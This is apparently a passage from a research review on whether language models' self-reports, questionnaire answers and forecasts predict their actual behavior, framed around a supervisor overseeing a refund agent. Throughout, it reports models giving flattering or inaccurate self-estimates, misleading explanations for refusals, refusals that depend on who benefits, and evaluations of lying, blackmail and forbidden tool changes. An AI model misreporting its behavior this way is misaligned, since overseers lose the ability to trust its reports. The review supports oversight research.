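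When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, questionnaire answers and behavior had an average correlation of +0.40 on the three tasks that involve deliberate choice (all except implicit bias). That is within the range for people, though it accounts for only about 16% of the variation in behavior. Big Five ratings collected under the same conditions had a correlation of at most +0.07 with behavior on those tasks. Only three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait gave a significant correlation, and two of those were in the wrong direction.

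A supervisor should therefore ask, "When a customer has lost the receipt, do you refund or escalate?" rather than "Are you lenient?" Even then, how well the answer predicts behavior depends on the model. Across all four tasks, the correlation between a model's ratings and its behavior was +0.75 for Claude 4.5 Haiku but −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which often did the opposite of what its ratings implied.

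### Priming and shared causes

Two things could explain why a model acts as it has just said it would. Something about the model or its settings may shape both the rating and the behavior (a shared cause), or the model's answers, as part of the conversation, may influence what it does next (priming). To distinguish these, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questionnaire and the task into separate sessions with the same temperature, seed and system prompt. The correlation should survive the separation if it is due to a shared cause and disappear if it is due to priming.

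The last column below shows whether a model behaved the same way with and without the questionnaire in the conversation, measured by the correlation between the two conditions across settings.

| Task | Ratings and behavior, same session | Ratings and behavior, separate sessions | Behavior with and without the questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | +0.45 |
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
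| Card game | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | +0.98 |

For sycophancy, the link between ratings and behavior disappeared. The ratings were fairly similar in both arrangements, with a correlation of +0.59, so the main change was in the behavior. Some models reversed their behavior, giving way to the user most after filling in the questionnaire in the settings where they gave way least without it. The correlation between behavior with and without the questionnaire was −0.96 for Qwen 235B and about −0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. Kocielnik and colleagues explain that models asked to evaluate a policy tend to adopt it without being told to.

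A supervisor can therefore change an agent's behavior just by asking about it. If the refund agent says at the start of a session that it stays firm when customers push back, it may then stay firm for the rest of that session. Its self-report will look accurate, but it will be weak evidence about sessions in which nobody asked. For this reason, Kocielnik and colleagues recommend collecting self-reports in a different session from the behavior they are meant to predict. A correlation within one session is also not evidence of privileged access, because an outsider could make the same prediction from the same answers.

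Most of the correlation for honesty remained, but it may not extend to actions such as issuing refunds. The honesty task measures how a model states and revises its confidence, so both sides of the comparison are things the model says about itself. Kocielnik and colleagues also call the result provisional because the two honesty policies were not opposites, so they could not run one of their checks.

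The link for implicit bias also remained, but it was inverse. A model made more stereotyped associations in settings where it stated a stronger intention to sort words without bias. The researchers had expected this, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show the same pattern. A supervisor could still learn something from the ratings, but would need to know about the inversion to avoid drawing the wrong conclusion.

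The model's weights were identical in all 54 settings, so the weights alone cannot explain any correlation that remains. Something that varied between settings, such as the system prompt, must have changed both the ratings and the behavior. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether self-reports follow a change of instructions than about whether they would follow a model update.

Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive correlation between ratings and behavior across sessions when all the tasks were combined. Kocielnik and colleagues tried to improve the correlation in the other nine by replacing the varied settings with 30 detailed personas, which might give a model a more definite identity across sessions. The personas made ratings more consistent between sessions in 75% of the combinations of model and task. But none of the nine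 gained a reliable link between ratings and behavior, and the correlation for honesty fell from +0.53 to +0.38.

### Differences between models

The questions in personality tests may also be unsuitable for language models. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. Their answers fell into five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Human raters scored 300 of these replies on the same five qualities, and a panel of three language models scored all 2,500.

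The average correlation between models' self-ratings and human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). The human ratings were noisy, but they correlated at 0.51 with the model panel's ratings, so noise alone doesn't explain the low correlation. People saw clear differences in how guarded the models were, yet self-rated guardedness correlated with human ratings at −0.14. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it as slightly more guarded. The correlation was highest for verbosity, at 0.40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance.

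Contreras's comparison shows that reading a sample of an agent's work can be much more informative than asking the agent to describe it. It is not a fair test of privileged access, because the raters could read the models' replies, while the models answered from general knowledge or dispositions in their weights.

How accurate an agent's self-ratings appear also depends on who rates its behavior. On responsiveness, self-ratings correlated at 0.53 with ratings from the panel of language models but only 0.18 with those from people. A supervisor who checked an agent's self-description only against another language model's opinion could conclude that it was accurate when people would disagree. Contreras raises the possibility, which the data do not establish, that language models share some idea of what a responsive assistant is like and that this idea influences both their self-ratings and their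 ratings of others.

*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), keeps the human questionnaires but bases each behavioral test on a particular statement. For example, the researchers turned a statement about considering another person's point of view into a claim that the model advises people to do so. They then wrote scenarios in which a user must choose between following that advice and doing the opposite. They compared the model's self-ratings with its advice only on scenarios that divided human respondents, because a sensible answer to an easy case reveals little about a model's habits.

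All 25 models placed themselves in the lower half of the scale for impulsiveness, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. These results may be compatible, because the middle of a seven-point scale need not correspond to acting impulsively half the time. It is more telling that the ratings often failed to predict which models would give more impulsive advice than others. Random variation is unlikely to explain this, because even on scenarios that split people evenly, a model gave the same recommendation in more than 91% of repeated runs, on average. The instructions required models to commit to one action, so the results may not apply to an assistant that is free to hedge.

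Agents that use tools give similar results. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ran 18 models on 86 everyday tasks, three times each, and recorded 23 habits, such as whether an agent states its assumptions and when it asks the user questions. Each model's self-report matched its most common behavior on roughly half of the habits. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time about the timing of questions, which has four possible answers, but a general idea of how AI agents behave might do as well as the models did. *Strangers to Themselves* tested for this and found that models' answers fit their own behavior only 0.02 better than they fit other models' behavior.

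Fish, Sosa and Murthy (2026) provide the best evidence for questionnaires in *Human-Like Generalization of Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They tested 54 models on surveys about taking risks, on choices between a lottery and a guaranteed payment, and on real dilemmas written by people, such as whether to start a new career. Another model compared pairs of answers to the dilemmas and judged which was riskier. The models' survey answers predicted how risky their advice was, while their lottery choices did not. People showed the same pattern when they rated advice on their own dilemmas. So a self-description can predict advice better than an artificial test of behavior does.

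This result is hard to reconcile with the findings on impulsiveness, but several differences may help explain the discrepancy. Fish and colleagues had about twice as many models and excluded those that answered too erratically. With only 25 models, Contreras could not rule out a moderate positive correlation for some individual traits. One of the risk surveys also includes questions about concrete choices, such as moving to a city far from one's family, which resemble the dilemmas. Using a model as judge could have inflated the link, given Contreras's finding, although Fish and colleagues checked their judge against human labels.

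### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists distinguish what people say they prefer from what their choices reveal. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models by comparing the principle a model claims to follow with the one that governs its choices in detailed scenarios. The study excluded Claude, one of its three models, from the comparison because Claude stayed neutral too often to have a consistent stated preference.

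How a study treats neutral answers can determine its result. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract, and then choose between actions in 3,000 dilemmas. They ranked each model's values twice, by its statements and by its choices. When models had to pick a side every time, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely between models. When models could answer "equal" or "it depends" to the abstract questions, they did so at least 48% of the time. Excluding those answers raised the correlation for Llama-3.1-405B from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When models could also stay neutral in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because too few firm choices remained to produce a reliable ranking.

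Part of the apparent gap between what models say and what they do therefore comes from forcing them to state preferences they do not have. A supervisor can avoid this by accepting "it depends" as an answer and relying only on the firm answers, but will then learn nothing about many of the cases. Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking in its system prompt. This did not reliably bring its choices into line with the ranking, and for Claude models it made the match worse. Evidently, a model's own words do not automatically prime its later choices, and a long list of abstract values may influence them less than a recent answer about the task at hand.

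In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute showed five leading models pairs drawn from 72 possible donation recipients and asked which they preferred in each pair. The models also ranked 36 of the recipients directly, and the two methods agreed closely, with rank correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. To test when these preferences carry over into behavior, the researchers then asked the models, in separate queries, for advice or help involving the same recipients.

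| Behavior in separate queries | Relation to stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advice on which of two recipients to give to | Rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Refusals to give such advice | More refusals for less-preferred recipients in all five models (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Accuracy on a reading test, with prize money going to a recipient | Slightly better for preferred recipients in two models, the opposite in one, no clear relation in two |
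| Success on multi-step agent tasks | No significant effect in any model |

Because the queries were separate, the models could not have been repeating their earlier answers. But asking which recipient a model prefers is very similar to asking which one a user should choose, so the first result mostly shows that the models answer similar questions in similar ways. The refusals are more impressive because nobody had asked the models when they would refuse. The null result on agent tasks is less certain, since the researchers tried only ten recipients per model and could have missed a small effect.

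The models sometimes gave misleading explanations for refusing. On the reading test, they occasionally said that helping would be cheating, when the overall pattern suggested they refused because of who would get the money. Nisbett and Wilson's subjects similarly gave a plausible cause for their behavior in place of the real one.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they say they prefer. They had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fitted a ranking to each model's choices. The rankings predicted 94% of the choices not used to fit them. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won.

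Judges who did not know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for the higher-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. An explicit appeal for effort produced better work in 25 of the 28, so the tasks did leave room for improvement.

Zhou and Ackerman's result limits what a supervisor can infer from an agent's stated preferences. It does not show that the preferences were false, since ranking one outcome above another is not a promise to work harder for it. The refund agent may consistently say that it prefers helping loyal customers, yet serve new ones equally well.

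### Stable descriptions and accurate ones

A supervisor can treat a changed self-rating as a warning only if the ratings stay stable when the agent hasn't changed. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this stability in a set of experiments called PERSIST, giving personality questionnaires to open models with 1 billion to more than 600 billion parameters. They put the questions in 250 random orders. Most experiments used a temperature of zero, so there was almost no sampling noise.

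Answers to the same question still varied with its position in the questionnaire. Larger models' answers varied less, but even models above 400 billion parameters had a standard deviation of more than 0.3 on a five-point scale. If the refund agent answered one such question in January and again in February, with the questions in a different order each time, the difference between the two answers would have a standard deviation of about 0.42, so a shift of less than about 0.8 points could easily be due to the order alone. Averaging many questions would reduce this noise. Always using the same order would remove it, but the results would then depend on an arbitrary choice.

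Paraphrasing the questions made the four largest models' ratings vary more than reordering alone did. Questions rewritten to suit language models produced about as much variation as the originals. Asking models to reason before answering usually increased the variation too, apparently because they produced different justifications on different runs. Showing models their earlier answers made the ratings of the four largest steadier but those of the smaller ones considerably less steady.

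Contreras, by contrast, found stable self-ratings, with correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated sets of runs. Much of the difference comes from the methods. Contreras asked each question in a fresh conversation and averaged over many runs and questions, whereas Tosato and colleagues measured individual answers within a continuing conversation. But when Contreras tested the same tendencies with short multiple-choice scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the self-ratings.

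A self-description is stable if the model repeats it when asked again, and accurate if it matches what the model does. The ratings from Contreras's questionnaire were stable but barely tracked behavior as people judged it. Han and colleagues found that the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant reduced the variability of Big Five ratings by 40%, but the ratings still predicted behavior poorly. A description can also be coherent without being accurate. In *Self-reported archetypes and behavioral failures in Large Language Models* (2026), commercial models' self-ratings combined traits in much the same way as people's ratings of fictional characters, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. This shows that the models have learned which traits usually go together, but not that they have those traits.

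Contreras suggests that training may teach a model to describe itself as a helpful assistant without making its behavior fit the description. The description could easily stay the same when the behavior changes. Suppose the refund agent reports every month that it checks the order before paying, and an update makes it skip the check. If its report doesn't change, the supervisor will see consistent self-reports and miss the change in behavior.

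An inaccurate self-description could still be useful for detecting change if its error stayed constant. If an agent always rates its leniency two points too low, the difference between its ratings in two months is still correct. Comparisons between models at one time cannot rule out a constant error. The correlations within single models that Kocielnik and colleagues measured are more relevant, and they were mostly weak or absent once the questionnaire and the task were in separate sessions. But the models' weights did not change in those settings. Experiments that fine-tune a model and then ask it to rate itself again directly test whether self-ratings track behavior when the weights change.

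## Models forecasting their own behavior

A supervisor can ask an agent what it would do in a particular case and then run the case. These forecasts are easier to score than questionnaire answers, such as an agent's rating of its own caution, because the predicted and actual behavior are described in the same terms. The supervisor can also compare the agent's forecasts with those of an outside observer, and a second model trained on the same facts about the agent makes this a demanding comparison.

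### A contest between two trained models

In *Looking Inward*, Felix Binder and colleagues showed models a prompt and asked about a property of the answer they would give. For example, a model might see "Near the summits of Mount" and have to name the second character of its continuation. If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". Other questions asked whether its answer would be an even number, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The researchers asked about properties because a model asked to predict its whole answer could simply respond to the original prompt instead. The models had to reply without writing out any reasoning.

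Binder and colleagues found that, before training, models predicted their own behavior little better than if they had always guessed the most common answer. They then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new kinds of prompts. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. This gain could have come from general patterns in the examples, so the researchers also trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples of the first model's behavior.

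| Model to predict | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. A shortage of training examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35%. Models trained on their own behavior also estimated the probabilities of their answers more accurately. On one task, the average gap between predicted and actual probabilities fell from 23.0 points to 8.7 with self-training, but only to 21.3 with training on another model's behavior. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each prompt, so the models could not have copied the probabilities from them.

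Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts its own behavior by simulating itself. While reading the question, it works out internally what it would write, then picks out the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed when the answer was long. They did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting how long their response would be, or whether a movie review they wrote would be positive. An agent may decide on a refund after several messages and database queries, which would be harder still to simulate.

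The advantage also disappeared when models had to predict whether they would change their answer if a user asked "Are you sure?", a tendency that a supervisor might well ask about. Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%.

Binder and colleagues also tested whether a model's forecasts change when its behavior does. They further trained the GPT-4o model that they had trained to predict itself, this time on 1,000 answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This changed its behavior on other prompts too. Where its answers had changed, its forecasts matched its new behavior 35.4% of the time and its old behavior 21.7% of the time, although the second round of training had included no forecasts.

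So a model's forecasts of its own behavior can track a change in its weights. A supervisor who had saved an agent's earlier forecasts could compare them with new ones to look for such a change. But nearly two thirds of the new forecasts were wrong, and the model was not asked to report whether it had changed. The experiment also had no other model forecast the same behavior for comparison, so it is only indirect evidence of privileged access.

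### Similar models predict each other

Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that when a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does, the advantage may only reflect how different the two models are. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles another, so it should predict itself best even with no self-knowledge.

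They tested the idea on 21 open models by measuring each model's preference between two sentences in two ways. The direct measure was the difference in log-probability, log *P*(*S*₁) − log *P*(*S*₂), which reflects how much more likely the model is to write one sentence than the other. For the other measure, they asked the model questions such as which sentence was better English. They then correlated each model's answers with its own probabilities and with those of every other model. Some pairs of models were very similar, such as copies of one model trained from different random starting points.

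The models usually identified the grammatical sentence, whether judged by their answers or by their probabilities, but the two measures agreed only weakly. A model's answers fit the probabilities of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. After accounting for similarity, the researchers found no further advantage for a model predicting itself.

This does not refute *Looking Inward*, because Song, Hu and Mahowald did not train their models in self-prediction, and Binder's models also did poorly before that training. But it exposes a gap in the earlier test, which had no nearly identical model among the competitors. Such a model, trained on the same 30,000 examples, might have learned to predict just as well.

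*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models are better at modeling themselves than others because they can use their own learned abstractions, which does not require awareness of their own processing. This explanation fits both results. From a supervisor's perspective, it would still count as privileged access, since most outsiders would lack those abstractions. Other apparent successes may require even less. In the tests that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined, a simple linear classifier matched the model's own performance using only a numerical representation of the input text.

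Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, propose a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal state is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same or less computation. They compare a model that fails this standard to a patient who correctly concludes that he has a fever by reading a thermometer that anyone else in the room could have read.

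Their example is the temperature setting. They were responding to earlier work in which a model wrote a sentence and then seemed to report correctly whether its temperature was high or low. They repeated the exercise with four GPT and Gemini models, but told them to write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" one or just a sentence. At every temperature, the models judged by the style of the text, nearly always reporting a high setting after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

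In a second experiment, models judged whether sentences had been written at a clearly low or high temperature. A model that had just written a sentence did no better than other models reading the same sentence, and neither did better than chance. If someone raised the refund agent's temperature, the agent would therefore probably not detect the change from its own writing, especially if its instructions required a formal style.

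### Predicting rates across situations

A supervisor usually wants to know how often the agent does something across many disputes, rather than the second character of one reply. *Strangers to Themselves*, by Phil Blandfort and Urja Pawar, is the largest test of whether models can predict such rates. It covers nine behavioral evaluations, 15 prediction methods and 12 models. The models include Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each counted twice because the researchers ran it with and without reasoning.

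All but two of the evaluations cover demographic bias, factual accuracy, giving in to a user who disputes a correct answer, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, choosing wrong answers that earn more points, and harmful acts such as blackmail. The other two use a simulated airline agent that can change bookings, a job very close to the refund agent's. Customers press it to break company policy, and the researchers record how often it makes a forbidden change and how often it hands the customer to a human.

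Each evaluation is divided into conditions, or kinds of situation, and measures how often the behavior occurs in each. In the test of giving in to users, a condition is an academic subject, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer there. For the refund agent, a condition might be "parcel lost in transit" and the rate might be how often it pays without checking the order. A method predicts the rate for every condition, and its score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A method can therefore score well even if all its estimates are too low, as long as they tend to be higher where the behavior is more common. A method that gives the same estimate for every condition scores zero.

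Measured rates are imprecise, so even a perfect predictor would not get a correlation of 1. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the correlation a perfect predictor would get, which they call the noise ceiling. They simulate repeated measurements, calculate the correlation between the repeats and take its square root. If the repeats correlate at 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a method that scores 0.4 reaches half the ceiling. They exclude combinations of model and evaluation with a ceiling below about 0.71, where measurement error would outweigh the real differences between conditions.

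Models also can't show self-knowledge where they all behave alike. To estimate how much of the reliable variation belongs to one model, Blandfort and Pawar calculate

model-specific share = 1 − (*r*_pool / *c*)²

where *r*_pool is the correlation between that model's rates and the average rates of the other models, and *c* is the noise ceiling. With a correlation of 0.6 and a ceiling of 0.8, the share is 0.44. It was only about 0.04 for factual accuracy, because models find the same subjects hard. It was about 0.97 for the airline agent's forbidden changes, so an agent that knew its own habits would have had a great deal to report.

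The most important control is to ask the same model the generic-subject question: how often would "capable AI agents in general" do the same thing?

| Information supplied | Who answers, and about whom | Average correlation with the model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
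| | An outside analyst, about the model | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| | Other models, each about itself | 0.35 |
| None | Average measured behavior of the other models | 0.53 |

Self-reports were almost useless when models were given only a description of the situation. Showing models the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but the generic question did just as well. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.10 to +0.03, so any advantage from asking about the model itself is probably very small.

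The average of other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. But averaging cancels some individual errors, which gives the average an advantage over a single model's answers. Comparing a model's self-report with its own answer to the generic question avoids this problem, so it is better evidence that the self-reports were mostly general knowledge.

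Records helped the models predict their own behavior, but no more than they helped other readers. The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, saw the same history as the model and predicted the model's other rates better than the model did. Claude Sonnet 4 might have been a better reader, so Blandfort and Pawar had six of the models read each other's histories as well as their own. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 when they read their own record and 0.25 when they read another model's. A supervisor who has logs of the refund agent's decisions therefore has no reason to prefer the agent's reading of them to another capable model's.

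Models' self-descriptions were especially poor predictors for the airline agent. They barely correlated with where the models made forbidden changes (r = 0.01) or handed customers to a human (r = 0.08), and they underestimated the rate of handovers by 38 percentage points on average. Other models' behavior did not predict the forbidden changes either (r = −0.09), so the only good option was to measure the agent itself. These correlations are imprecise because the final test included only seven airline conditions.

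### The flattering shift

Models mostly gave more favorable estimates when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their estimates for themselves were 15 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 11 to 19), or 9 points lower when they could see the exact items. For factual accuracy, where a high rate is good, their estimates for themselves were slightly higher. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is more exploratory than their main comparisons.

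A further experiment with six smaller models suggests why. When asked how often they would do something, the models answered exactly zero 72% of the time. Changing only the subject of the final question to AI agents in general reduced this to 49%. The models seem to treat a question about themselves as a request to state their policy rather than to estimate a rate, as they do for agents in general. If the supervisor asks the refund agent how many of 100 lost-parcel claims it would pay without checking, it may reply "none" because its instructions forbid doing so, regardless of how often it actually does.

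The supervisor could get a less flattering estimate by asking about AI agents in general. But that answer wouldn't be specific to this agent, so it would be no better at revealing a change. The models also ranked individual items differently for the two questions, so removing the bias from the self-report would not produce the generic answer.

Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge several limits. The tests are public, and models that recognize them may behave unusually well. In the agent evaluations, models forecasting from the "exact items" saw only the start of each task, so a poor forecast may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long interaction. Some leading models never misbehaved on certain tests, so there was no misbehavior to predict. A single percentage may also leave out what a model knows about when its behavior varies. Finally, the researchers could not fully distinguish ignorance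 from deliberate misreporting.

Three of the 13 results specified in advance did not hold up on the final test data. One concerned larger models. The leading models' self-reports were only 0.02 better than smaller models', but the confidence interval is −0.12 to +0.17, so a real improvement remains possible.

### Training a model on its own record

Models that can't predict their own behavior might be trained to do so. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of how often they agreed with various kinds of statement. They then tested how well each model predicted its tendency to say yes regardless of the question, using categories excluded from training. The correlation between Llama-3.3-70B's predictions and its own behavior rose from 0.46 to 0.93.

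But the training also changed the behavior that the models were learning to predict. Llama's measured tendencies shifted by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.05 for Gemma-4-31B. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the trained Llama partly described its behavior from before the training. A shop that fine-tuned its refund agent on last month's decisions would face the same problem, because the new agent's information about itself would be somewhat outdated. The shop could measure the agent's behavior again and retrain it, but that might change the behavior again.

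Training on rates also produced no broad improvement across the original evaluations. Self-reports on demographic bias improved for all four models, but for three of them, part of the gain came from their behavior becoming more like that of other models, which made it easier for anyone to predict.

The researchers also repeated the kind of training used in *Looking Inward*, with 30,000 questions about properties of single responses.

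| Model | Accuracy on single responses, before and after | Correlation of self-reports with rates, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

All four models became better at predicting single responses but barely improved at predicting rates. Blandfort and Pawar tentatively suggest that when a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain information about the response it is about to give, and training can teach it to report that information. A rate across many situations may not be present in the activations at any one moment, because it is the combined result of how the weights respond to each situation. If so, training can do little more than teach the model the number as a fact. The researchers did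 not examine activations to test this explanation.

### Explanations that help an observer

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) uses a different method and reaches a more favorable conclusion. It tests whether a model's explanation of one decision helps a predictor, usually a different model, to predict the first model's next decision. For example, a model reads a description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and explains why. The predictor sees that answer and a description of a second patient who differs in one or two respects, such as age. It then predicts the first model's answer for the second patient, once without the explanation and once with it.

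Their score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

An explanation's gain is the proportion by which it reduces a predictor's error rate, so raising accuracy from 70% to 79% is a gain of 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, each model's average gain was between 11.0% and 36.5%. The explanations therefore contained useful information about how the models made decisions.

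To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families.

| Model family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from another model's explanation | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
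| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

These differences are statistically reliable but small. An outsider's explanation provided at least 88% of the benefit. Since predictors without explanations were wrong roughly 30% of the time, the extra benefit from the model's own explanation is about one percentage point of accuracy. Part of that extra benefit may come from the model's written reasoning, which the outsider didn't have. The Gemma models don't produce such reasoning, and they had the smallest advantage, though it was still above zero.

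Explanations can also mislead. Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoids active intervention when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, though a supervisor relying on that explanation would have predicted that it would let the car continue again.

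Mayne and colleagues caution that their score is an average, which may be inadequate where a single failure is dangerous. They also studied yes-or-no decisions in which models had no obvious reason to misrepresent themselves. Their results suggest that asking the refund agent "Why did you refuse this claim?" would help a supervisor predict how it would handle a similar claim today. Detecting change would require comparing last month's explanation with this month's decisions, which they did not test.

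### Predicting the effect of an edit

Two studies from August 2026 asked models to predict how a change to a prompt would affect their behavior, and neither found a consistent advantage for models predicting themselves. In the first, a benchmark, Zeng and colleagues asked models nine kinds of question about themselves. They scored each model by how far it beat a simple rule based on its overall behavior, such as always giving the most common answer.

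Even leading models made simple mistakes in forecasting their own behavior. In one example, GPT-5.5 correctly answered an arithmetic problem with 623. Adding a short misleading statement to the problem changed its answer to 622 in nine of ten trials, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's in all ten. Both models had predicted that the statement would not change their answer. In another example, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a problem would call a common built-in Python function, but only one of five samples did.

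Zeng and colleagues improved the scores of three families of open models through reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct predictions. To test whether the models were learning about themselves, the researchers trained some to predict how often an edit would change a different model's answer. A Qwen model predicted Llama's behavior better than Llama did. Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did show an advantage in predicting their own behavior when compared with each other, but overall, success depended at least as much on general ability as on whether a model was predicting itself.

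*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used behavior that arose in real conversations. Their software looked for surprising responses, edited the prompt and measured whether the behavior became more or less common. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30.

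The researchers trained two Qwen models to predict the effects of such edits on themselves. Both improved substantially on new cases, but only to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had read the same transcripts without special training. Karvonen and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Karvonen and colleagues note that earlier studies had conflicting results on whether models have an advantage in predicting how a hint planted in the prompt will affect them.

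### Why the studies disagree

The conflict could come from what the models had to predict, the outsiders they competed with, or the models themselves.

| Study | What the model predicts or explains | Outsider | Own-model advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Looking Inward* | A property of one short answer | Another model trained on the same facts | 13 to 17 points of accuracy between Llama 70B and GPT-4o |
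| *Looking Inward* | Whether it changes its answer when challenged | Another model trained on the same facts | None |
| Song, Hu and Mahowald | Its own preference between sentences | Models of varying similarity, including near-twins | None beyond similarity |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | Its temperature setting | Another model reading the same sentence | None |
| Mayne and colleagues | Why it made one decision | An explanation by a model from another family | 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain |
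| Zeng and colleagues | How often an edit changes its answer | Another model with similar training | None in general, with one exception |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Whether an edit changes a behavior | Another model trained on the same data | None |
| *Strangers to Themselves* | Rates across situations | Generic questions, other models and an analyst | None, or about 0.02 in correlation |

Differences between the models are probably not the main cause of the conflicting results. *Looking Inward* used the same two models and the same kind of competition throughout, but found an advantage for short answers and none for giving in to a challenge. Blandfort and Pawar's trained Llama improved greatly at predicting single responses but hardly at all at predicting rates. Using a weak model can still affect the result, since GPT-3.5 had an advantage of less than one point even on short answers.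 But *Strangers to Themselves* and the study by Mayne and colleagues both included leading models and reached different conclusions.

The target of the prediction explains more. Models have the clearest advantage when predicting their own short answers, which they might work out while reading the question. Predicting the effect of an edit is harder because the model must work out two responses and compare them. To predict a rate, it must combine many responses, including some it would give only occasionally. This account fits the results from *Looking Inward* and *Strangers to Themselves*, although no study has tested it by changing only the target, in small steps. Blandfort and Pawar did not train outsiders to predict single responses, so their training shows that models can learn the skill but not that it depends on privileged access.

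Some of the remaining advantage probably comes from the choice of outsider. Neither *Looking Inward* nor Mayne and colleagues compared a model with its near-twin, and the one study that did found no advantage beyond what similarity would explain. It would help to train two copies of a model, differing only in their random starting point, on the same facts about the first copy. If the second copy predicted the first as well as the first predicted itself, the advantage would come from having a similar model rather than from having access to oneself. A shop that kept a copy of its old refund agent could then use the copy to forecast the old agent's decisions about as well as the old agent could.

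The results also conflict less than they appear to. Mayne and colleagues compared thousands of pairs of cases, so they could detect an advantage of about one percentage point in accuracy. Blandfort and Pawar had 7 to 33 conditions per model and evaluation, so they could easily have missed an advantage that small. Both sets of results fit the view that models have a little information about themselves that outsiders lack, and that this information adds very little to what a supervisor could learn from another model.

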